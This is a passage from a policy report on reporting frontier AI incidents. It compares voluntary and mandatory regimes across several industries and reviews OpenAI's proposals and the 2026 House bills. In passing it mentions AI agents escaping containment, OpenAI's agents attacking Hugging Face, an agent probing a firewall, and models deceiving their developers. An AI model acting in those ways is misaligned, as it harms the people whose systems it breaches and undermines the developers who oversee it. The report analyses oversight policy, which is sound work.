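The "liability protections" in OpenAI's March 2025 terms could discourage reporting if they apply to everyone who takes part, because they would reduce the losses that follow exposure as well as the cost of reporting. If a broad shield cut C from 50 to 30 and L from 20 to 5, the limit would fall from 14 to 7, and some companies that would have reported would stay silent. A shield that covers only what a company has reported lowers c without changing the cost of hiding an incident. A legislator who wants incident reports should therefore limit the protections to what companies report.

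### Objections to OpenAI's terms

Most published criticism of the 2025 proposals concerns enforcement rather than incentives. The most detailed is an annotated copy of Lehane's August 2025 letter to Newsom. The copy is unsigned, but in *OpenAI #14* Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, attributes the notes to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The notes point out that OpenAI could leave its testing agreement with CAISI at any time, and that nothing guarantees it would listen if the tests turned up something worrying. The same post quotes Brundage calling the arrangement "a voluntary agreement to do some tests sometimes with a friendly government agency".

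Because a company can leave the agreement freely, the agreement adds nothing to F. This would matter less if the company lost its exemption by leaving. But under the letter's proposal, California would treat a developer as compliant when it "enter[s] into" an agreement, and the letter did not mention what happens if the developer later withdraws. Brundage also thought CAISI was unlikely to press a company hard, because it is not a regulator and was in a politically difficult position.

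*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds (2025), distinguishes harmonization from substitution. Under harmonization, governments align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, but each keeps the power to enforce its own rules. Under substitution, a company that meets one set of rules automatically satisfies the other. Lehane, nomadsvagabonds argues, used the language of harmonization in his letter but asked for substitution. CAISI's evaluations may be classified, need not become public and are not enforceable under California law, so the state would lose information about incidents and gain nothing it could check.

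The essay concedes to OpenAI that California should not run tests on classified biological threats, and that a strong federal framework would be better than a patchwork of state laws. But several of its quotations from OpenAI's letter do not match the text that OpenAI published. In one, the letter asks California to recognize "compliance" with federal and international frameworks, when Lehane asked it to recognize signing them. The real wording supports the essay's argument better, since a company can sign a framework without complying with it.

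In an interview for *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the letter's provision could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key duties. Lehane, by contrast, described OpenAI as having worked to improve SB 53.

These critics show that the proposed terms would not stop a company from hiding an incident, but none shows that a company has hidden one because reporting was voluntary. Arnold went further at an August 2026 event that LawAI (2026) held with a Washington think tank, saying that voluntary reports had proven insufficient. Yet in the several weeks before the event, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each announced serious failures to contain AI agents, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that state law required OpenAI to disclose its own. Companies do sometimes volunteer damaging news, though OpenAI's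 announcement came five days after the victim had published its own, when exposure was nearly certain. The first disclosure may have made the other companies more willing to come forward because it drew attention to such failures, which raises q, and because they would no longer be alone, which lowers c.

### What a voluntary channel can do

Defenders of voluntary reporting can accept the formula and try to lower c, the cost of a report. Cutting that cost by 1 does as much as adding 5 to the penalty, because the company bears the cost for certain but the penalty only one time in five. To bring the report costing 30 under the limit of 14, officials could cut its cost by more than 16. The alternative is to add more than 80 to the penalty, an increase few legislatures would pass.

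Several ways of lowering c are well known. Arnold and Llerena, who favor mandates, would let companies anonymize and combine their reports, guarantee confidentiality, and ask for only a short notice while engineers are still dealing with the incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a government database that would give contributors benefits such as trend analysis and bulletins on good practice. If the benefits are worth more than the trouble of reporting, c becomes negative and a company reports regardless of q. Anthropic's work with the nuclear stockpile agency is roughly an example of this, since the company cannot get the classified knowledge anywhere else.

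California already offers some of this protection, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. A federal channel would have to offer more to lower the expected cost of reporting further, most obviously by keeping reports from state attorneys general. But a company that escapes all consequences by reporting has less reason to prevent the next incident. One compromise is to penalize companies that report, but set the penalty somewhat below what they could expect to pay on average if they stayed silent. This preserves most of the incentive to be careful but removes much of the incentive to report.

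Trust is harder to put into a formula. A company that deals with the same officials at every launch can see whether its earlier reports stayed confidential, and it has a working relationship to lose if they catch it hiding something. McGregor credits aviation's record to a culture that treats the first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. If such a relationship were worth another 40 to the company, the limit would rise from 14 to 22, which is substantial but still not enough for the report costing 30. Trust also needs officials who stay in their jobs, and CAISI's director changed twice in 2026.

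The case for voluntary reporting is strongest for near-misses. State laws mostly cover events that have already hurt someone, and no legislator can list in advance every odd thing an agent might do. Engineers may mention to testers they trust that an agent probed a firewall and gave up. The formula shows why such events are likely to come out only in conversation. If exposure of the event would cost the company $5 million, plus another $5 million for having hidden it, and the chance of exposure is one in fifty, the company will report it only if doing so costs no more than $200,000. Fear of exposure won't produce many reports at that level. Friendly contact that costs the company little might, and a legal duty that brought lawyers into every meeting could make such contact rarer.

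*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request, suggests that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters share an interest in revealing. Frontier developers share an interest in knowing about a hostile group that is attacking all of them. They have no shared interest in publicizing one company's escaped agent, with one possible exception. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good statistics, the public will blame careful companies for harm done by the least responsible one. That gives careful companies a reason to want everyone's incidents on record, but it gives a careless company no reason to report its own.

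Defenders also point out that companies ignore weakly enforced mandates. The California report cites low compliance with rules on reporting adverse reactions to vaccines. This is limited evidence about AI developers, because a clinic that fails to report a reaction is more likely to be busy than hiding something, and an easier form might lead it to report. The general point still holds, because a $1 million penalty alone barely changes the formula's result, and a state office that never checks the reports it receives does little to raise q.

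A weakly enforced duty to report can still change the other terms. It makes silence unlawful as well as embarrassing, which raises L, and it gives a whistleblower something specific to report, which raises q. Lawyers who might advise a company against volunteering an account of a failure can hardly advise it to break the law to avoid filling out a short form. If every developer has to report, one that does so no longer stands out. The California report recommended mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for the businesses and people who use their models.

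OpenAI has since moved in this direction, asking Congress in September 2026 for federal rules that include incident reporting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. By then its agents' attack on Hugging Face was public, and a company already harmed by the disclosure of an incident has good reason to want its competitors required to disclose theirs.

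## Comparing voluntary reporting in other industries

If companies weigh the consequences of reporting in this way, they will use a voluntary channel mostly for reports that do them little harm and withhold the more damaging ones. No channel for AI incidents has run long enough to test this prediction. But federal agencies have taken voluntary reports about cyberattacks, aviation, medicines and driverless cars, some for decades, and auditors and researchers have counted the reports.

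### Cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest existing law to the exchange that OpenAI proposed. It lets companies voluntarily share technical information about cyberattacks with the government and with each other, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing. The main federal recipient is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). This report calls it the cybersecurity agency because its initials, CISA, are easy to confuse with CAISI.

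The act also overrides state laws, but only those that restrict or expressly regulate the sharing itself. A state law that requires companies to tell customers about stolen personal data still applies to a company that shares everything it knows with the federal government. OpenAI went much further, proposing relief from separate safety duties in exchange for taking part.

Companies also give up little by sharing this information. The act covers "indicators" of an attack, such as unusual network traffic that reveals someone probing for weaknesses, and measures to defend against it. A company can share these without admitting that anyone broke in. In the AI debate, this would count as general risk information, which companies have the least reason to withhold.

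In 2016 the cybersecurity agency opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which members' computers exchange cyber threat indicators in real time (DHS Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, 2025).

| Year | Federal members | Other members | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
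| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared indicators fell and recovered largely because of two members. A federal body that had contributed about 9 million indicators stopped sharing in 2022 over what FedScoop quotes as "unspecified security concerns" about moving its data. In 2024, a newly joined cybersecurity company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all members and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. A voluntary AI channel would have far fewer members, so one departure could reduce reporting just as much.

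Membership fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024 and has barely recovered. DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) recommended that the agency get members to share more and hire the staff it needed for outreach, and DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information. In 2024 the inspector general faulted the agency for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors, and a year later the agency was still carrying out the resulting recommendation.

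Defenders of the act also have evidence. According to Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*, inspectors general from seven parts of the government jointly judged sharing under the act adequate, though they found barriers. The private members who gave DHS auditors feedback called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 members approached responded. Companies can also share under the act without using AIS, and one member may pass on indicators from many customers. The decline of AIS therefore doesn't show that the act failed, only that protection from lawsuits was not enough to keep companies in the government's own system, even for information that takes little effort to share.

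Before Congress added a duty to report, the government relied mainly on victims to volunteer news of attacks on their own systems. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the change to two attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, hackers hid code in a software company's updates and used it to enter federal agencies. The government found out because FireEye, a security firm that was also a victim, chose to disclose the attack. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line for days. FireEye's disclosure is a good example of a company volunteering damaging news about itself, but it also left Congress wondering what other victims had not disclosed.

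The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The law covers about 316,000 organizations, according to Poireault (2026) in *US*. If the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency suspects that one of them has failed to report, it can request information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department for court action.

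Congress also protected the reports. Regulators may not punish a company using information they have only because the company reported it under CIRCIA, and people suing the company cannot obtain the report or use it as evidence. A company that waits for a subpoena loses much of this protection. The act therefore reduces the legal risk of reporting without making it safer to stay silent, which the broad "liability protections" in OpenAI's March 2025 terms might not have done.

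More than four years later, the duty is still not in force. The agency missed its 2025 deadline and a September 2026 target, then sent the final rule to the White House on October 1. The rule was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Industry groups are partly responsible for the delay. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists their objections that the rule covered too many companies, would flood the agency with trivial reports, and did too little to fit in with existing duties. The last objection resembles the AI developers' argument about patchworks. CIRCIA addresses it by exempting a company that already reports to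 another federal agency from reporting again if the two agencies have agreed to share information.

The agency that will receive these reports lost about a third of its staff in 2025. It has since hired more than 200 people and expects over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

Congress wrote the 2015 cyber information-sharing act to expire after ten years. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the act lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, and that Congress revived it with short extensions, the latest of which runs out on December 11, 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee in charge, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck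 in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes a letter from 35 business associations in support. Congress has also extended the act through temporary funding bills, and on December 5 a congressman told a defense conference that another such bill, running into March, was likely (Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*).

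Companies evidently value the protection, since 35 associations are lobbying for it. The lapses matter for an AI bill because a company that shares information in reliance on legal protection needs to know that the protection will continue.

A company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim of someone else's crime, but a developer that reports an escaped AI agent may be reporting that its own product committed the break-in. The developer therefore has more to lose by coming forward, so AI developers would probably volunteer less than companies hit by cyberattacks do.

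### Aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to these events.

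The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules of flying, started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. Within four months it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports in its place, because it thought people would report more if the enforcer never saw their names. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes this arrangement.

Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude. The pilot sends NASA an account with a detachable strip that carries the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and the FAA promises not to ask for the report or use it for enforcement. If the FAA learns of the error another way, say from radar, it can still put a violation on the pilot's record. But it will not impose a fine or suspend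 the license if the pilot

- acted inadvertently,
- committed no crime, had no accident and showed no lack of competence,
- has had no violation in the previous five years, and
- can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

Aviation lawyers warn that these conditions are enforced. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which a pilot lost the waiver because the conduct, though not deliberate, was not inadvertent.

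The program received about 400 reports a month at the start and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It has now received more than 2.3 million in total. NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 a month now, though it received 8,846 in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts from the reports, which also contributed to the 1981 rule barring unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of a flight. NASA concedes that nobody can say how many crashes the program has prevented, and a rise in reports may reflect easier forms rather than more candor. But no other voluntary channel considered here has a comparable record.

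NASA attributes the steady flow of reports to its position between regulator and industry. In a 2025 paperwork filing, it wrote that people who report to it, rather than to an employer or an enforcer, are assured of confidentiality and protection from punishment. According to the FAA's circular, confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. Like NASA, CAISI cannot fine anyone, but its ties to the Commerce Department and the White House would give a developer less reason to trust it.

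The FAA's circular states that the voluntary program does not replace the mandatory reporting duties of aircraft operators and manufacturers. Operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of any accident and of listed serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). They must then file a written accident report within 10 days (eCFR's *Reports and statements to be filed*). A manufacturer must report any defect that it determines has caused one of a list of dangerous events (Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of failures, malfunctions, and defects* (2011)), and has 24 hours to do so (Code of Federal Regulations (2014)). NASA passes any report of an accident or a crime to the authorities without removing the names.

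Voluntary reports in aviation mostly concern errors that ended safely. Even then, a pilot gets relief only from the penalty for the reported mistake and must still follow every flying rule. An equivalent for AI would leave California's SB 53 in place, and the state would waive the fine when a developer promptly reported an inadvertent breach.

Nearly everyone who files aviation safety reports with NASA is an individual, and this limits the comparison with AI reporting more than anything else. A pilot cares more about keeping a license than about the airline's reputation. Keeping quiet is also risky, because controllers, cabin crew and the other pilot may all have seen the same error. A company deciding whether to report itself is in a different position, and aviation has a separate program for companies.

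The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) lets airlines and manufacturers disclose their own apparent violations to the agency. The FAA will generally forgo a civil penalty if the company comes forward before the FAA finds out, the violation was inadvertent, and the company stops it at once and carries out a lasting fix. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA need not accept these terms, and that it can shut a company down if it decides the disclosure casts doubt on the company's fitness to operate. These terms are stricter than those NASA offers pilots, and they are the closer model for an AI developer. The program works only because the FAA can impose penalties and its inspectors might find the violation first.

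### Medicine

Drug safety separates voluntary from mandatory reporters more clearly. Doctors, nurses and patients may report suspected drug reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but no federal rule requires them to. FDA regulations keep a volunteer's identity confidential and override state laws that would allow its disclosure. This is another narrow use of preemption, limited to protecting the person who reports.

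*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of reactions never reached such systems. The median was 94%, and half the studies fell between 82% and 98%. The median was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

García-Abeijon and colleagues (2023) updated an earlier review of the reasons health workers give or show for not reporting adverse drug reactions. The most common were ignorance, including the belief that only serious reactions count, and lethargy, so most of the missing reports are not being concealed. A doctor loses almost nothing by reporting or by forgetting to report. Easier forms and reminders can help with forgetting, but they would do little to get reports from a company that has taken legal advice and decided to say nothing.

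Regulators can still learn a lot from the 6% of drug reactions that doctors report, because millions of patients take the same drugs and an unusual cluster stands out even in a small sample. Frontier AI doesn't have numbers on that scale. If its few developers had 20 serious incidents in a year and reported them at the same rate, the government would learn of about one.

A drug manufacturer must send the FDA a report within 15 days of learning of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, including one that a doctor mentioned to it voluntarily. The FDA can withdraw approval of a drug if its manufacturer fails to report. Most of the reports in the agency's database come through manufacturers.

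Mandatory reporting does not guarantee candor either. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to leaving safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia out of required FDA reports for years, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered unlawful marketing of other drugs. But prosecutors could charge the company with a crime because the law required the data, and they could not have done so if the reports had been optional.

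### Driverless cars

In June 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety standards and can order recalls, launched a voluntary program called AV TEST. Its purpose was to show the public where automated vehicles were being tested, not to collect crash reports. Companies and states could share their testing locations, and NHTSA put them on an online map. Nine companies and eight states joined at the start. Participants got publicity, and nobody faced a penalty for staying out. Tesla, which had by far the most cars with advanced driver assistance on American roads, was not among the nine companies.

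A year later NHTSA ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report crashes. Unlike CAISI, it needed no new statute, because Congress had already given it the power to demand safety information from carmakers. The order covered any crash in which an automated system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company could not avoid reporting because the software had switched itself off just before the collision. Companies had one day after learning of a crash to report it if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, a vehicle was towed, or a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. Fines could reach about $23,000 a day, up to about $115 million.

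By mid-May 2022 NHTSA had received 392 reports of crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them from Tesla. It had also received 130 reports of crashes involving more fully automated vehicles. Tesla's share partly reflects its cars' ability to send crash data home automatically. A carmaker that collects less data learns of fewer crashes and so reports fewer. An AI law that depends on what a developer "discovers" has the same weakness.

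NHTSA loosened the order in 2025 under pressure from industry, but reporting is still mandatory. The agency extended the one-day deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, including automated-vehicle crashes that cause less than $1,000 in property damage.

The most instructive case is a crash report by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise filed its report with NHTSA on time but left out the dragging, which the car's own video had recorded.

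California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. It accused Cruise of not showing it the dragging, which it said it had learned about from another government agency. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid a further $500,000 fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Those sums were trivial for its owner, General Motors, but losing the permits was not, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis that December. The state's power to stop operations had more effect than the federal fines, and two agencies sharing information caught an omission that either might have missed alone.

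NHTSA has an advantage over any AI regulator because a car crash leaves a wreck, witnesses and often a police report, while an AI agent that breaks out of its limits inside a company's network may leave evidence only in the company's logs.

### What the California experts concluded

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which experts advised Newsom in June 2025, draws on several of these systems. It calls for mandatory reports from developers and favors starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because systems with broad criteria have received too many unhelpful reports. The list would then widen as reports reveal what it misses. California widened its data breach law this way, amending it several times as new threats appeared. SB 53 closely follows the advice to start with a short list, but it is unclear whether the legislature will widen it later.

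The experts also insist that someone has to read the reports. They cite an estimate that administering and reviewing CIRCIA's reports will cost the cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits probably far exceed that. A handful of frontier developers would generate a tiny fraction of the paperwork, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of an AI reporting system, but such a system would still need expert staff.

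One passage suggests something close to OpenAI's exchange: a developer that does enough testing before release, and publishes a summary of the results, might be exempted from mandatory reporting. Supporters of a trade can fairly quote this, though it asks more than OpenAI offered, since the testing has to be verifiable and the results public. But the suggestion is hard to reconcile with the experts' own reason for collecting reports, which is that incidents reveal harms nobody thought to test for. Cruise had tested its cars extensively and was still surprised when a collision with another driver's car threw a pedestrian under one of them.

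Their claim that hybrid systems have already worked is also too strong. Their example is the cybersecurity agency's portal, which accepts both mandatory and voluntary reports. But CIRCIA's reporting duties had not taken effect when they wrote, so the portal provides little evidence about whether private companies comply with a mandate. Aviation would have been a better example.

### Which conditions recur

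| Field | Voluntary channel | What a reporter gets | Mandatory rule beside it | Result on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Companies and agencies to the cybersecurity agency | Protection from suits over the sharing | Companies, within 72 hours; not yet in force | AIS fell from 304 members in 2020 to 105 in 2024 |
| Aviation | Individuals to NASA | Anonymity; waiver of some penalties | Operators immediately; manufacturers within 24 hours | 106,087 voluntary reports in 2023 |
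| Medicine | Clinicians and patients to the FDA | Confidentiality | Manufacturers, within 15 days | Median of 94% of reactions unreported |
| Driverless cars | Companies and states to NHTSA | Publicity | Companies, within one day at first, now five | Nine companies joined AV TEST at launch; 522 crash reports in the order's first ten and a half months |

In every field, Congress or a regulator made reporting of the worst events mandatory. Aviation required accident reports before NASA received its first voluntary one. The other industries added or extended reporting duties after relying on cooperation. An AI arrangement with no mandatory reporting would be the exception, and its supporters would need to explain why AI developers can be trusted with more discretion than airlines or drug companies. They could answer that the industry is young and nobody knows yet which events matter, which is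 a reasonable argument for requiring reports of only a few kinds of events.

These programs also protect those who report, and the protection is almost always tied to the report. CIRCIA shields what a company files, the FAA waives the penalty for an error that a pilot has disclosed, and the FDA keeps the names of voluntary reporters confidential. None of these exempts the reporter from the underlying safety rules. Where Congress and the FDA overrode state law, they did so to keep people reporting or to keep names confidential.

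Separating the agency that receives reports from the one that enforces the law seems to matter much less when reporting is compulsory. NHTSA and the FDA both enforce the law, and companies report to them because they must. Separation is useful when reporting is voluntary and reporters fear punishment. NASA is the only clear success of this kind among these examples, but its reports come from individuals, so CAISI may not be able to repeat that success with companies.

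The aviation model could also be used for something none of the 2025 proposals included, a confidential reporting channel for AI engineers. NASA runs a similar system for railroad workers on behalf of the Federal Railroad Administration. Railroads that choose to join agree not to discipline employees for qualifying events the employees report. AI engineers have no government license that could be suspended, so a waiver like the one pilots get would not help them. Protection from discipline by their employers would help a good deal, especially for engineers outside the safety teams, whom SB 53's whistleblower protections mostly don't cover.

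Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI companies than for airlines. NASA can remove an airline's name from an account of a missed altitude and nobody will guess which of thousands of flights it was. An account of an agent escaping from a cluster of many thousands of chips could have come from perhaps half a dozen companies, and each would know whether it was theirs. The recipient might have to hold such reports for months before publishing them, or publish only the lessons.

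## Setting enforceable terms: the federal bills of 2026

None of the 2025 proposals would have required developers to report incidents. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress to make incident reporting mandatory, and two members of the House had written a bill to do so. The White House's position changed less, and its own scheme remained voluntary.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that the order asks companies to submit new models for government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft, which the White House scrapped in May, would have required 90 days of testing. Trump signed the smaller version in private after weeks of internal conflict.

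The National Security Agency will administer classified benchmarks for the models under a scheme that is "voluntary in form", according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds that agencies must prioritize defending government computer systems. In the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

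The review gives the government access to a model shortly before its public release. It does not show what an agent did inside the company the week before, and it does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use. Trump also could not offer relief from state law in return.

Ten days later, on June 12, the administration also used compulsion. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recounts that it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock takes no side on whether the decision was wise, but objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise, improvised with powers that Congress had not designed for AI models, and gave the company no due process. A developer's lawyers could conclude that volunteering information to the government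 is risky.

### OpenAI's second offer

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a new proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which starts from the premise that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". The company asked Congress to turn the shared elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national rules, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, secure unreleased model weights and report critical safety incidents. They would face "enforceable consequences" if they did not.

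The proposed relief changed too. In March 2025 Lehane wanted liability protections for companies that took part. The 2026 blueprint rules out "blanket safe harbors", and Congress would override state laws on the same frontier safety risks only after the federal framework is in place. States would keep control of subjects such as youth protection and electricity policy. This is a far better offer for states, although OpenAI did not specify the deadline for a report, the office that would receive it or the size of any penalty.

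The reporting duty covers incidents "involving deployed models", a phrase OpenAI did not define. Both of the House bills that followed define deploying a model as making it available to someone outside the company. Under that definition, a developer would not have to report an agent that escaped during internal use. OpenAI may have intended something wider, since elsewhere it refers to "highly capable internal deployments". But it proposed to cover those through periodic outside assessments, which could reach CAISI months after an escape. Deleting "involving deployed models" would make clear that the duty also covers incidents during internal use.

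OpenAI also wanted CAISI, once it had enough staff and expertise, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. This limited role is defensible for an office with about $15 million and no settled director, and a company that released a model against published advice would face pressure to justify its decision. But the arrangement would give nobody the power to stop a dangerous release.

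If CAISI missed its statutory deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers have a fair reason to want this, because an underfunded office could otherwise delay a product indefinitely. But cutting CAISI's budget would then weaken the testing requirement without anyone voting to repeal it. Congress could reduce the damage by requiring that the evaluation continue after release and that the developer publish the result.

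### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before its formal introduction. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to Bullock, Trahan said that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill. Two more members from each party joined them. One, Erin Houchin of Indiana, made the industry's case in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Obernolte's office, 2026), warning against falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The sponsors made their own argument for a single framework in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

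The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) runs to 269 pages, many of them on schools and jobs. Its part on frontier models would require a developer to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

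The draft lists three such incidents: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of the model, and "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". An incident counts even if nobody is hurt, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The think tank also notes that the list leaves out a model that deceives its developer, which SB 53 covers. The item on risk-mitigation measures, however, is too broad. Users often get models to ignore their safeguards, and each success is arguably a failure of those measures. Industry groups complained that the federal rule on reporting cyberattacks would flood an agency with trivial reports, and the same complaint would be justified here.

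Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to audit them every six months. A violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office highlights $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029, more than either of the outside estimates of what CAISI needs. That figure is an authorization, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

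In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce laws of general application and laws on activities after deployment, and people would keep the ordinary right to sue over an injury. The federal reporting and audit duties would expire after the same three years.

Bullock called this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written. He saw real gains in federal rulemaking because the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard, whereas California has no realistic way to demand more than the cursory framework xAI publishes to comply with SB 53. Auditors paid by the companies will also compete to be lenient unless somebody licenses them. He objected to the preemption clause because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating",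 so nobody can predict which state laws it would remove. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal duty to report incidents replaces the equivalent state duties, and likewise for audits and transparency.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* records that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the idea had already brought Trahan significant pushback. By contrast, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

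### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925. The House sent it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill supplies formal text for one part of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fixes several faults in the June draft. It drops failed safeguards from the list of incidents and restores deception of the developer. The list now matches SB 53's, except that a theft of weights or a loss of control counts even if nobody is killed or injured. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model, the company would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that this had happened.

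Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every report from a developer. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports too, and those who did could sue over violations.

The fine is again up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and it applies to every frontier developer, while SB 53's fine applies only to large ones. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the same daily structure in the June draft might be less stringent than state law, because a state could seek several fines for several violations on one day. That may be true for a company that breaks many rules at once, but a company that hides one incident would face a much larger penalty under the daily fine. In the earlier invented example, a penalty of 100 raised the highest reporting cost a company would accept from 14 to 34. At $1 million a day,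 the fine would reach that level after 100 days of silence.

Audits would make it harder to keep an incident hidden. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to their records, staff and systems. The bill now defines a large developer mainly as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The biggest developers would also need a licensed verification organization that reports at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident. If audits doubled the chance of exposure in the example from 0.2 to 0.4, the limit would rise again, from 34 to 68. Audits would also address much of the objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation that SB 53 would make a poor national standard because nobody systematically checks compliance.

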